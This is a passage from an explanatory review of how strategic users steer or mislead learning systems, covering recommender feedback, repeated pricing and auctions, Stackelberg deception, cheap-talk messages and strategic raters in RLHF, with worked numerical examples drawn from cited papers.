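Haupt's doctoral thesis, *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences* (2025), suggests that users can cause this asymmetry by trying to correct the platform's picture of them. In the film example, minority users avoid mainstream films, so the platform always recognises them, but it misjudges half of the majority. As a result, minority films go to 72% of users, although only 42% belong to the minority.

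### False ratings that help other people

Steering by some users can also make recommendations better for others. Fedorova and colleagues modelled campaigns in which people deliberately interact with content that they think an algorithm suppresses. The modelled platform uses collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. It finds patterns of taste in the whole table of ratings and keeps only those with the largest singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern.

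For example, suppose ten users rate two videos. Eight users rate the mainstream video 2 and the niche video 0, and the other two do the opposite. The singular values of the two patterns are 5.66 and 2.83. If the platform drops every pattern with a singular value of 3 or less, it learns nothing about the niche video and shows the mainstream one to everyone.

Suppose two of the eight mainstream users help the minority by rating the niche video 1, although they do not care for it. The weaker pattern rises to 3.05, and the platform keeps it. The platform then shows the niche video to the two people who like it, and the other eight still get their favourite. If the two helpers had rated the niche video above the mainstream one, the platform would have shown it to them too. Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign can work if the false ratings are high enough to preserve the minority's pattern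 but low enough that the platform does not classify the helpers as minority users.

Their platform treats every rating as sincere. A strategy-aware learner that corrected the two false ratings to 0 would go back to showing the mainstream video to everyone. To preserve the benefit, it would have to infer not only the helpers' true tastes but also that they wanted to change what other people see.

Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where readers track and review books. They fine-tuned a small language model to recommend young-adult books and then repeated the training with simulated campaign activity added to the data. The original model mostly recommended popular books to readers with niche tastes. The campaign improved recommendations for the readers it was meant to help, with very little effect on overall accuracy. But it included 80% of the readers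 who mainly liked the most popular books, far more than the organizers of a real campaign could expect.

### Why the data mislead when the algorithm changes

Platforms also use their data to decide how to change their algorithms, and steering can make the predictions behind those decisions wrong. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* studies this in a repeated game between one user and a platform. The platform commits to an algorithm and a set of user models. In each round it recommends something, observes the response and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A strategic user works out which model the platform will eventually settle on for each way she might behave. She then chooses the behaviour that brings her the best long-run recommendations, allowing for the effort of behaving differently from how she naturally would.

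The user in the paper's comedy example likes four fifths of the horror films on a platform and one fifth of the comedies. The platform assumes that she clicks either only on horror, only on comedy, or on anything. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform infers that she clicks on anything and shows her equal amounts of both, so she likes about half of what she sees. If she ignores the comedies, it infers that she clicks only on horror and shows her only horror, so she likes about 80% of what she sees.

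The platform also earns more clicks in the short run. More generally, the researchers prove that steering helps a platform with a fixed algorithm if the platform's interests are close enough to the user's.

But the platform now has a false record of her taste in comedy. Suppose it considers a filter that reduces toxic content but would also remove many of the horror films she likes. The platform infers from its data that she never clicks on comedies, so it expects the filter to reduce clicks. With fewer horror films to choose from, though, she might click on comedies instead. The researchers construct a case in which the platform correctly predicts its results under the current algorithm but expects a change to reduce clicks when it would increase them.

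A more detailed user model does not necessarily solve the problem. The researchers prove that the error can be close to the largest possible even if the platform can describe the user's current behaviour almost exactly and the new algorithm is almost the same as the old one. A small change to the algorithm can make a different strategy best for her. The proof shows such users and algorithms can exist, but not how common they are.

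A user's hidden goal would be a better basis for prediction than their current behaviour, because a platform that knew the goal could work out how the user would respond to a new algorithm. The researchers consider this approach but expect it to work only in simple settings. On a large platform, users have many different goals and can react in many ways, and the platform cannot observe everything that affects them.

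### Trust as an alternative to interpretation

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* describes how platforms and users can end up in a "cat-and-mouse game". A platform that no longer considers its users' likes reliable may start to measure how long they look at each post. When users find out, they may change how they scroll. The platform then needs another signal, and its users trust it less.

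The researchers argue that platforms should instead remove the reasons for steering. They call a platform trustworthy if a user gains nothing by steering and gets at least a certain benefit from behaving naturally. The second condition matters because a platform that recommends only videos everyone hates also gives users no reason to steer.

A user may distrust a platform because it has no accurate model of her, for example if she is a horror fan who also enjoys a few comedies. She may also distrust it because it cannot detect changes in things like her mood. Someone who sometimes wants serious videos and sometimes light ones may keep two accounts so that the platform does not mix them up. A user may also distrust a platform that reacts too strongly, filling her feed with similar items after one click.

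The researchers recommend letting users choose between several algorithms and giving them an easy way to report problems. Choosing an algorithm lets a user reveal part of her goal directly, so she has less need to express it through false clicks. Feedback can also show the platform where its user models fail. But a user can steer through feedback too, by exaggerating her complaints if she thinks this has more effect. The paper does not test either recommendation on real users.

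### When users know that the platform reads their steering

Like the word-search learner, a strategy-aware platform may misinterpret its users once they know how it works. If the *Hobbit* viewer learns that the system can separate her opinion of the film from her wish for fantasy, she may start answering faithfully and click "dislike". If the system still treats her clicks as steering, it would infer that she wants crime drama.

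The severity of this error depends on how many users have changed. In the first section's example, a strategic user clicks "like" with probability 0.88 if she wants fantasy and 0.12 if she wants crime drama. Suppose that 80% of users have gone back to faithful answers and that 10% of these like the film, whichever genre they want. A "dislike" then gives odds of 1.2 to 1 in favour of crime drama, but a platform that still assumes everyone is steering would put them at 7.4 to 1. The same click therefore means something different once other users have adapted, even if this user has not.

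In their game, Haupt and colleagues assume that users know a strategy-aware platform's policy from the start and that the platform has already allowed for their response. The platform avoids this error because users learn nothing later that would make them change. To achieve this, a real platform would have to explain its policy, keep to it and correctly predict how people will react, even though they act on their own theories about the algorithm.

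People can also react quickly to new information, as participants did in the music-player experiment. If a platform announced that it could recognise strategic likes, its users might therefore change their behaviour before it had collected enough data to update its user model.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* proves that a platform can end up worse off after adding a user model that fits a strategic user's behaviour more closely. A user sometimes chooses behaviour that the platform will misinterpret in a way that suits her, as when the horror fan ignores comedies. If the new model removes that misinterpretation, her recommendations may get worse, and she then has to depart further from her natural behaviour to get what she wants.

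The platform in that result has learned how the user steers but not the goal behind her steering. If it had inferred that she wants mostly horror and a few comedies, it could have given her that mixture, and she would have had less reason to steer. The result is therefore a reason to avoid user models that predict strategic clicks better but don't represent the user's goal.

The more recent models do not settle how users adapt to a platform that interprets their steering. Haupt treats errors as fixed, and Fedorova and colleagues consider a single round with a platform that takes its users' ratings at face value. An experiment would need at least two stages. People would first use a system without knowing that it interprets strategic answers, then keep using it after learning that it does. If the researchers assigned the goals, they could measure whether the system still inferred them correctly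 in the second stage.

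## Can the goal still be inferred when the user gains by hiding it?

A user has little reason to hide her goal from a system that will only use it to help her. If the system might use it to charge her more, she may choose answers that mislead it. In the model by Haupt and colleagues, the platform had the same payoff as its users, but a seller's payoff differs from its buyers'.

Suppose a company sells a subscription for January and again for February. A keen customer values each month at 10, a casual one values it at 4, and the company considers the two equally likely. The company sets the February price after seeing whether the customer bought in January. The customer's hidden goal includes how much she is willing to pay.

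If only keen customers buy in January, a purchase gives the customer away. The company then charges her 10 in February, which leaves her with no gain. A refusal makes her look casual and brings the price down to 4, which leaves a keen customer with a gain of 6. Let d be the weight she gives to February compared with January. At a January price of p, a keen customer gains 10 − p by buying and 6d by refusing, so she reveals herself only if:

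p ≤ 10 − 6d

With d = 0.5, the company can charge up to 7 in January and still have every keen customer buy. With d = 1, the limit is 4, but casual customers also buy at that price, so the company learns nothing.

A keen customer who refuses a price of 8 is steering, because the subscription is worth more than 8 to her and the faithful answer would be to buy. A naive learner infers that she is casual, while a strategy-aware learner accounts for the possibility that she is keen but cannot distinguish her refusal from a casual customer's.

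But keen customers can't always refuse. If they did, the company would learn nothing from a refusal and would charge 10 in February, since half of its customers would pay that. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, a keen customer facing a price between the limit and 10 buys one time in three. After a refusal, the probability that she is keen is 40%, so the company earns the same on average from a February price of 4 or 10. The company learns about 0.19 bits on average from the January choice, compared with one bit when every keen customer buys.

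The company does best without a commitment if it charges exactly the limit in January:

| Customer's weight on February (d) | January price | Company's average revenue over both months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |

If the company instead commits to a price of 10 for both months, it earns 10 on average. A price of 9.99 would give keen customers a positive reason to buy. Refusing to buy in January no longer lowers the February price, so keen customers have no reason to hide. The company earns more by committing than by learning if d is above two thirds.

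The company still finds out in January who is keen, but it has promised not to use the information. In February it will be tempted to break the promise by offering a price of 4 to the customers who refused, which would bring in another 2 on average. If keen customers expect this discount, they again have a reason to refuse in January.

### Learning prices from a buyer who looks ahead

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies the same problem over many rounds. Its example is online advertising, where one advertiser may buy thousands of slots a day through the same exchange. When nobody else bids, the seller in effect names a price and the advertiser accepts or refuses it. The seller doesn't know what a slot is worth to the advertiser and can learn this only from the advertiser's answers.

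Researchers usually judge such a learner by its regret, the revenue it loses compared with some benchmark. The standard benchmark is the best single price in hindsight, given the answers that the buyer actually gave. Suppose that a slot is worth 1 to a buyer who refuses every price above 0.05. The seller's algorithm will settle on prices around 0.05. Its regret will be small, because she would have refused anything higher, but it will have lost almost all of the revenue it could have earned. Amin and colleagues point out that an algorithm with lower regret falls for this trick faster. They propose a different measure:

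strategic regret = revenue from the best fixed price with a faithful buyer − actual revenue with a strategic buyer

In this model, the seller announces its algorithm in advance, and the buyer then chooses the answers that give her the largest total gain across all rounds.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports that the choice of learning rule also matters in games where everyone's payoffs are known. Learners with low regret against the best single action can still be manipulated, so that a partner keeps getting more than she could by openly committing to a strategy. Learners with low "swap regret" can't be manipulated this way. Swap regret measures, for each action, how much better the learner would have done by switching to another action in the rounds when it chose that one. But these games have no hidden goal, so the result doesn't show how a seller could discover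 what a buyer would pay.

In the model by Amin and colleagues, the seller's success depends on how impatient the buyer is. If she values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, the weights of all her rounds add up to roughly 1/(1 − γ), which they call her horizon, T_γ. A buyer with γ = 0.9 has a horizon of 10 rounds, so she will not give up much now for a lower price a hundred rounds later.

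Their simplest algorithm, for a buyer whose value never changes, starts at the highest price and lowers it slightly after each refusal. It never raises the price, so a purchase cannot count against her. She can still hold out for a better price, but each refusal costs her a purchase and gains her only a small reduction. Over a million rounds, the recommended reduction is 0.1% per refusal. For a buyer who values the good at half the starting price, their theorem then gives these limits:

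| Value of a round compared with the one before | Buyer's horizon | Largest share of revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 rounds | 1.2% |
| 99% | 100 rounds | 9.2% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 rounds | 50% |

When the buyer's value varies from round to round, a second algorithm tries out several prices and then keeps to the best one for a while. Only her answers in the trial rounds affect later prices, so she has a reason to lie only in those rounds. Amin and colleagues therefore make the trials longer than accurate estimates would require, so that a buyer who lies has to give up more purchases.

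No algorithm can remove the problem entirely. Amin and colleagues prove that, with prices between 0 and 1, for any algorithm some buyer causes a strategic regret of at least T_γ/12, where T_γ is the buyer's horizon. If she cares equally about all rounds, her horizon equals the number of rounds, so the regret grows in proportion to that number.

This limits only what the seller can earn. A seller that set prices at random would still get truthful answers, since the buyer's answers would not affect the prices, and it would soon have a good estimate of her values. But once it used that estimate to set prices, a fully patient buyer would have a reason to distort it. As Amin and colleagues note, economists had already found that sellers gain nothing by basing prices on the past purchases of a buyer who anticipates this, even when they know how buyers' values are distributed.

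Amin and colleagues also cite evidence that advertisers have behaved strategically in real search-ad auctions. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) describes how bidders can manipulate a seller that learns its reserve price, the lowest price it will accept, from their earlier bids. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) gives buyers simple strategies for such auctions, including when several of them are strategic, and a way to calculate what revealing their values would cost them.

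### Acting as if one had a different goal

A user can also consistently act as if she had a different goal. Researchers study this in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. The leader can be a system that tries to learn the follower's payoffs from those responses.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example that we can apply to a video service. The service decides what share of its videos carry an advert, and a viewer decides whether to stay. The service earns 1 when she stays and sees an advert. Watching a video is worth 1 to her without an advert and 0 with one, and leaving for another service is worth 0.2.

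| | Viewer stays | Viewer leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Advert | Service 1, viewer 0 | Service 0, viewer 0.2 |
| No advert | Service 0, viewer 1 | Service 0, viewer 0.2 |

If a share x of the videos carry adverts, staying is worth 1 − x to her, so she stays as long as x is at most 0.8. A service that learned this from her faithful behaviour would put adverts on 80% of its videos. It would earn 0.8 on average, and she would get 0.2.

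Suppose she instead behaves as if the other service were worth 0.9 to her, and leaves whenever more than 10% of the videos carry adverts. The service then settles on 10% and earns 0.1, while she gets 0.9. Watching her for longer cannot expose her, because she does exactly what a viewer with a better alternative would do. A naive learner would only become more certain, wrongly, that the other service is worth 0.9 to her.

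Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value, which is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. The video service cannot guarantee itself any payoff, since the viewer could always leave, so this limit does not protect it.

A follower could bluff crudely by responding in the way that hurts the leader most unless the leader does what the follower wants. The leader could notice this deception if no consistent set of payoffs explains the behaviour. But Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always efficiently compute false payoffs that explain its behaviour and lead to the same outcome. A learner therefore cannot rely on inconsistencies to detect a pretence.

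Their calculation leaves out what the follower gives up while the leader is still learning. If the video service tries adverts on half of its videos, a faithful viewer stays and gets 0.5, but one who is pretending must leave and gets 0.2. She loses 0.3 in each test, but if the pretence succeeds, she later gains an extra 0.7 per round. After ten tests, she would need a little over four of those later rounds to recover her loss. Longer testing makes pretending less attractive, as in the auctions, but a patient viewer will still pretend.

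### Choosing responses that pretenders dislike

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, show that a leader can sometimes remove the reason to pretend. In their example, rangers can patrol one of two areas and a poacher goes to one of them. Poachers of type A and type B are equally common and differ only in what they earn from a successful raid:

| Rangers patrol | Poacher goes to | Rangers' payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
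|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

If the rangers know the poacher is type A, they do best by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to him. Gan and colleagues assume that an indifferent poacher chooses the area that is better for the rangers, so he goes to area 1 and they earn 0.5. If the rangers know he is type B, they patrol each area half of the time and earn 0. A type A poacher can therefore act like type B so that the rangers patrol both areas equally, and earn an average of 1 in area 1 instead of 0.

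The rangers can respond by patrolling area 1 just over half the time when they believe they face type B. A real type B poacher then prefers area 2. To pass for type B, a type A poacher has to go there too, and he loses a third of a point on average. He does better to behave faithfully and earn 0.

With this policy, the rangers lose only 0.005 points against type B. They earn 0.2475 points on average across both types, compared with 0 if type A deceives them. The policy changes what type A would have to do to pass as type B, so the rangers do not need to get better at recognising type A.

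Gan and colleagues prove that, in general, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best such policy unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may randomise between strategies and considers only policies that make faithful behaviour the follower's best choice. Ignoring the possibility of deception can also leave the leader much worse off. In another of their examples, a leader that trusts its followers earns almost nothing, while one that plays the same strategy against everyone earns 0.5.

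The follower's deception can also help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get −2 if neither cooperates and −1 if both do. A follower who normally could not be trusted to cooperate acts as if he values cooperation highly. The leader therefore commits to cooperating, and both get −1. The leader is wrong about the follower's goal but better off than if it had been right.

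In practice, a user may be able to pretend only to a limited extent. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) models this with a budget that limits the total squared difference between the follower's actions and those that would be best for him in each round alone. Over T rounds, the leader's unavoidable worst-case regret grows in line with the budget, but no slower than log T and no faster than T. If the budget is small, the leader can therefore learn almost as well as from a faithful follower.

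Their proof also shows why it is not enough for the leader to be good at telling followers apart. If the leader could accurately distinguish two followers with similar goals, one of them could gain by imitating the other. Güçlü and colleagues also had to account for what the manipulation itself reveals, since followers with different goals manipulate differently. They show that this information cannot reduce the worst-case regret below the order of log T.

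In one of their examples, a small amount of manipulation makes the leader's estimate more accurate. The true value is 1, but a poor learning rule estimates 0.46 on average. The follower wants the leader to believe the value is 3. With a small budget, he can raise the average estimate only to 0.48, which is closer to the truth and reduces the leader's regret by about 0.3%. With a larger budget, the leader's regret rises above its original level.

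### Using answers only after a delay

A system can also discourage deception by reacting slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system base each decision only on answers at least D rounds old. A false answer then hurts the user immediately, but she has to wait D rounds for any benefit.

For example, suppose a customer values each month of a subscription at 10, this month's price is 7, and γ = 0.9. By refusing, she gives up a gain of 3. Suppose also that one refusal would permanently lower the price from 10 to 4 once the company reacted, D months later. She would then gain 6 in every month from then on, which is worth 6 · γ^D/(1 − γ) to her today. This is 54 if the company reacts the next month, so she refuses, but only 2.8 if the company waits 29 months, so she does better to buy.

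With payoffs between 0 and 1, Haghtalab and colleagues show that a user never gains by giving up more than a small amount ε today if the delay is at least:

D = T_γ · log(T_γ/ε)

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 70 rounds. For γ = 0.99, it is 922.

Even with the delay, a user who is almost indifferent may lie for a tiny future benefit, because she loses very little by lying. The system therefore needs a learning method that tolerates wrong answers in such cases. For instance, an ordinary binary search for a buyer's fixed value offers the middle price and discards half of the range after each answer. Haghtalab and colleagues' version discards only a quarter, which leaves a margin for a lie near the middle. It needs 17 questions instead of 7 to narrow the range to a hundredth of its original width.

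Between questions, the seller charges a price low enough for the buyer to accept. Regret then grows as log T + T_γ · log T_γ, ignoring constant factors. For a million rounds and a horizon of 100, that is about 470, compared with 100,000 for the falling-price algorithm of Amin and colleagues.

To set the delay, the system has to know how patient the user is. Haghtalab and colleagues offer a version that works without this information for some of the games they study, including pricing. It runs several copies of the search, each with a longer delay than the last, and combines their results. The user must also believe that the system ignores her recent answers. They imagine a third party that holds the answers back, which would make this easier to believe.

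A seller could avoid the problem by basing each customer's price only on what other customers did. As Amin and colleagues note, a buyer has no reason to lie if her answers affect only later buyers' prices. But the seller then makes no use of what this customer reveals about her goal.

### What can a free message convey?

A customer who refuses a purchase gives something up, but a user can often tell a system what she wants without giving anything up, and the system can't check whether it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed such messages between a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on what she says. They found that when the two want different things, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the true value falls in.

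Suppose a customer reports damage to her insurer. The damage is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only she knows the amount. The insurer wants to pay exactly that amount, but she wants b more, where b is called the bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual payment and the one they want. If the insurer believed exact figures, she would add b to hers. If it subtracted b from every claim, she would add 2b. Exact figures therefore cannot be reliable, however the insurer interprets them.

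A choice between "minor" and "serious" can be. Suppose that customers say "minor" when the damage is below a threshold c. The insurer pays the average for each message, which is c/2 for "minor" and (1 + c)/2 for "serious". A customer whose damage is exactly c wants c + b. For her to be indifferent, this must lie halfway between the two payments:

c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, so c = 1/2 − 2b

At a bias of 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, and the insurer pays 0.15 or 0.65. A customer with damage of 0.2 wants 0.3, so she prefers 0.15 to 0.65 and says "minor". The message reveals 0.88 bits about the damage.

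The same reasoning shows that N different messages can be informative only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. This allows up to seven messages at a bias of 0.01, three at 0.05 and two at 0.1. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the threshold would have to be at zero or below, so everyone would say "serious" and the insurer would learn nothing.

Crawford and Sobel prove, under further assumptions, that the person who acts on the message does better as the two sides' interests become more similar, provided that both sides use the most informative equilibrium. Other equilibria exist, including one in which the insurer ignores everything customers say. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects incorrect statements in the original proof that messages divide the values into ranges, and confirms the theorem.

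Customers also lose because the insurer can't trust their reports. At a bias of 0.1, a customer's average loss is 0.041 with two messages. If all customers could commit to reporting the exact damage, the insurer would believe them and their average loss would fall to 0.01. But without a binding commitment, each customer would gain by overstating her claim.

Exact reports can become informative again when lying is costly. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, added a second kind of message to the model, on which misreporting is costly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts two older approaches, one in which people can withhold information but not lie and one in which they can say anything.

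In the insurance example, suppose that overstating the damage by e costs the customer k · e², perhaps because she has to produce false evidence. If the insurer subtracts b/k from every claim, her best choice is to overstate by b/k. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, every customer overstates by 0.1, so a strategy-aware insurer subtracts 0.1 and learns the exact damage.

This requires the insurer to know both b and k and the scale to leave room for exaggeration at the top. If k falls to 0.1, customers would have to overstate by 1, the whole range of possible damage. When the scale ends at 1, customers with different amounts of damage will make the same claim, and the insurer can't tell them apart.

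### When does hiding pay?

A user gains by hiding her goal if the future benefit of misleading the system, multiplied by the weight d she gives the future, is greater than what she loses now by answering falsely. The keen subscriber who refuses a price of 8 gives up 2 today to gain 6 next month, so she gains by refusing if d is above one third.

The viewer who clicks "like" on *The Hobbit* would lose by hiding her goal, as long as the service uses it only to choose films. She wants the system to work out why she clicked, so better inference helps her, whereas it would make the subscriber more careful.

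The same viewer can be in both positions. Suppose better recommendations are worth 5 a month to her, but a service that noticed her enthusiasm would charge her 6 more. She would do better hiding her interest in fantasy, even though she would like the recommendations. Ideally she would reveal which films she wants and hide how much she would pay for them, but a single click may reveal both.

Patience has opposite effects in the two cases. A patient viewer will sit through a few poor recommendations to teach the service what she likes, while a patient buyer will refuse many good offers to keep the seller from learning what she would pay. Similarly, when users lose nothing by giving a false answer, a viewer can easily steer a helpful service towards her goal, but a buyer can also easily imitate someone else.

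The remedies for deception can hinder helpful steering. In the experiment by Colella and colleagues, participants had five or ten queries to guide the program, so a delay of 70 rounds would have made guiding it impossible. A film service that reacted only to old clicks would give viewers less reason to lie about what they would pay, but would also make them wait for the films they asked for. It could avoid this wait by using recent clicks to choose films and committing not to use them to set prices.

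Such a commitment works only if users believe it. A customer who wrongly suspects that her clicks affect her price may hide her goal from a service that would only have used it to help her.

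## What happens when language models learn from strategic feedback?

Companies that train language models combine feedback from many people. A person who wants to change how a model behaves therefore competes mainly with other raters, whereas the keen subscriber was up against a seller. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score r, so that the scores account for the raters' choices as well as possible. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry rule:

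P(rater chooses A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is the noisy-rational rule with two options and β = 1. If raters choose A over B in 73% of comparisons, A's score is one point higher than B's, and at 88% it is two points higher. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

The rule treats each choice as depending only on the quality of the two answers. It has no term for how the choice affects the model's later behaviour, so the reward model is a naive learner. A rater who slightly prefers A, and would choose it 73% of the time if answering faithfully, can choose it every time and appear to have a much stronger preference.

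### Why raters exaggerate

Suppose three raters say how formal a model's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system uses the mean of their reports. If they want 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and report this honestly, the mean is 0.5, which is too formal for the first two and not formal enough for the third.

The rater who wants 0.2 can pull the mean down by reporting 0, and the one who wants 0.9 can pull it up by reporting 1. The middle rater can then get the mean she wants, 0.4, by reporting 0.2, because (0 + 0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.4. This is an equilibrium because the other two would like to move the mean further but are already at the ends of the scale.

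| Rater wants | Rater reports | What a strategy-aware system can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | She wants 0.4 or less |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | She wants exactly 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | She wants 0.4 or more |

A naive system would be wrong about all three. A system that accounts for strategic reporting can infer that a rater who reports 0.2 could have moved the mean either way, so the outcome must be what she wants. But a rater would report 0 whether she wanted 0, 0.2 or 0.35, so no user model can tell these goals apart.

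The system can't always recover the middle rater's preference either. If she wanted 0.25, she would also report 0, and the mean would be 1/3. The system would learn only that two raters want 1/3 or less and one wants 1/3 or more. The middle rater also has to predict the other raters' reports, which real raters can rarely do.

If the system uses the median report instead of the mean, raters have no reason to exaggerate. Truthful reports then give 0.4. The rater who wants 0.2 can't lower this by reporting 0, and she would raise it by reporting more than 0.4. The same is true in reverse for the rater who wants 0.9. Moulin proved in 1980 that the median has this property whenever the options lie on a line and everyone prefers outcomes closer to her own ideal. In this example, the mean also gives 0.4 when raters steer, but the median rule lets the system learn what all three raters want.

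Raters of language models usually compare answers rather than place themselves on a scale, but they can exaggerate in comparisons too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review, describes how pooling comparisons can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone judges every pair honestly, A wins eight comparisons, B wins seven and C wins none. If the two who want B falsely choose C over A, A wins only six and B comes first.

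### How much damage one rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses raters who steer in this way. Each rater has her own reward for every answer the model could give, and a strategic rater compares answers as if her rewards were different. The system should maximise the average reward across raters. The paper calls a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by giving false comparisons, whatever the other raters do.

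They show that existing methods are not strategyproof. In one of their examples, with labels added here, one rater values only detail and another values only friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. A is worth 1 to the two raters together and B is worth 0.75, so the system gives A. But the first rater can pretend to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail. A then seems worthless to her, so its apparent total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75, and the system gives B. The value she gets rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. As in the Stackelberg games of the previous section, the system cannot detect the pretence from her answers alone.

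A single rater can do much worse damage. In another of their examples, every other rater benefits from A but prefers it only mildly, and the strategic rater benefits very slightly from B. She pretends to care as strongly as the method allows about a feature that only B has and nobody values. The system switches to B, and the raters lose almost all the benefit they could have had.

Preventing this can lower the average reward that raters receive. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method (one in which no rater gains by misreporting) achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. Their proof treats the raters as voters and the answers as candidates. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that can elect at least three different candidates and never rewards false votes must always elect the favorite of one fixed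 voter. Suppose each voter gets a reward of 1 from their favorite. The fixed voter likes A best and B almost as much, while everyone else likes B best and gets almost nothing from A. The rule chooses A, which gives a total reward of about 1, although B would have given almost k. With ten raters, the group gets about a tenth of what it could have had. The researchers also extend the bound to methods that choose at random.

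### A median for many features

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as detail and friendliness, and that the system can vary each feature independently. The system can then decide separately whether to have more or less of each feature, and a median works for each decision.

Their method estimates each rater's weights from her own comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. If the median weight on friendliness is positive, more friendliness is better, whatever the weight's size. A rater therefore gains nothing by overstating a preference when the estimates are exact, and reversing one can only hurt her.

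With a limited number of comparisons, estimation errors leave her some room to gain. The researchers show that her gain is at most in proportion to:

κ · √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she makes, and κ is larger when the system can learn little from her comparisons about some of the ways it could behave. If she makes four times as many comparisons, the limit halves. The guarantee for the group requires more comparisons from each rater. One part of the possible loss grows as k · √(d/n), so with ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that part the same.

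Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the best possible result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The preprint's proof relies on a lemma that the median of many raters' weights approaches their mean, but this fails when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of raters give jokes a weight of −0.1 and 40% give them a weight of 1, the median is −0.1 and the mean is 0.34, and adding more raters in the same proportions will not close the gap. The method would then remove jokes even though the group as a whole would be better off with them.

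The assumption that features vary independently is also doubtful for text, because more detailed answers are usually longer. The preprint contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on a real language model.

### Voting on each choice

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different strategyproof method. For each choice the model will face between two answers, each rater's preference counts as a vote for one of them. More votes for an answer can never make the model less likely to give it, so a vote for the answer a rater likes less can only hurt her. She also cannot exaggerate, because a vote does not record how strong her preference is. One version picks a rater at random for each choice and follows her preference.

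They also show that ordinary RLHF is closer to this method than it seems. If the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training, its average effect on raters is the same as if it picked a random rater each time and copied her answer. So if every rater always chooses the answer she prefers, ordinary RLHF gives no one a reason to misreport.

The settings differ from those in the earlier examples, which explains the apparent contradiction. The two raters who falsely chose C over A lost nothing, because the system then gave only the overall winner. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model will later have to choose between A and C itself, and the false votes make it more likely to give C. Noise also matters. A faithful rater with a mild preference might choose A 60% of the time and could increase her influence by choosing it every time, but a rater who already chooses it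 every time can't exaggerate further.

In the worst case, picking a random rater can lose almost all of the group's possible benefit. This happens when a few people care a great deal about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite, as in the example about jokes. Wojtowicz and colleagues examined how often it happens, using people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food charity, trolley problems and answers from language models (2,387 people in the last dataset). In all four datasets, the random-rater method lost only a limited part of the best possible total, although some people were still worse off than with a model that answered at random. The calculations assume the recorded choices are sincere, so they measure how much benefit is lost by preventing steering, but not whether anyone steered.

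Payments are another way to encourage honest feedback. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a scheme from auction theory in which each participant pays for the loss her report causes others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payments that can encourage honest opinions when no one can check the truth. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Payments would be particularly hard to use with anonymous chat users, because *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that even contracts and performance tests are not feasible for them.

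### Giving accurate raters more weight

An earlier approach uses later evidence to check what raters said. In the model of Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, each rater states the probability that one answer is better than another. The system trains on a weighted average of these probabilities and later finds out which answer its customers preferred. It then updates each rater's weight:

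new weight = old weight · (1 − α · average squared error)

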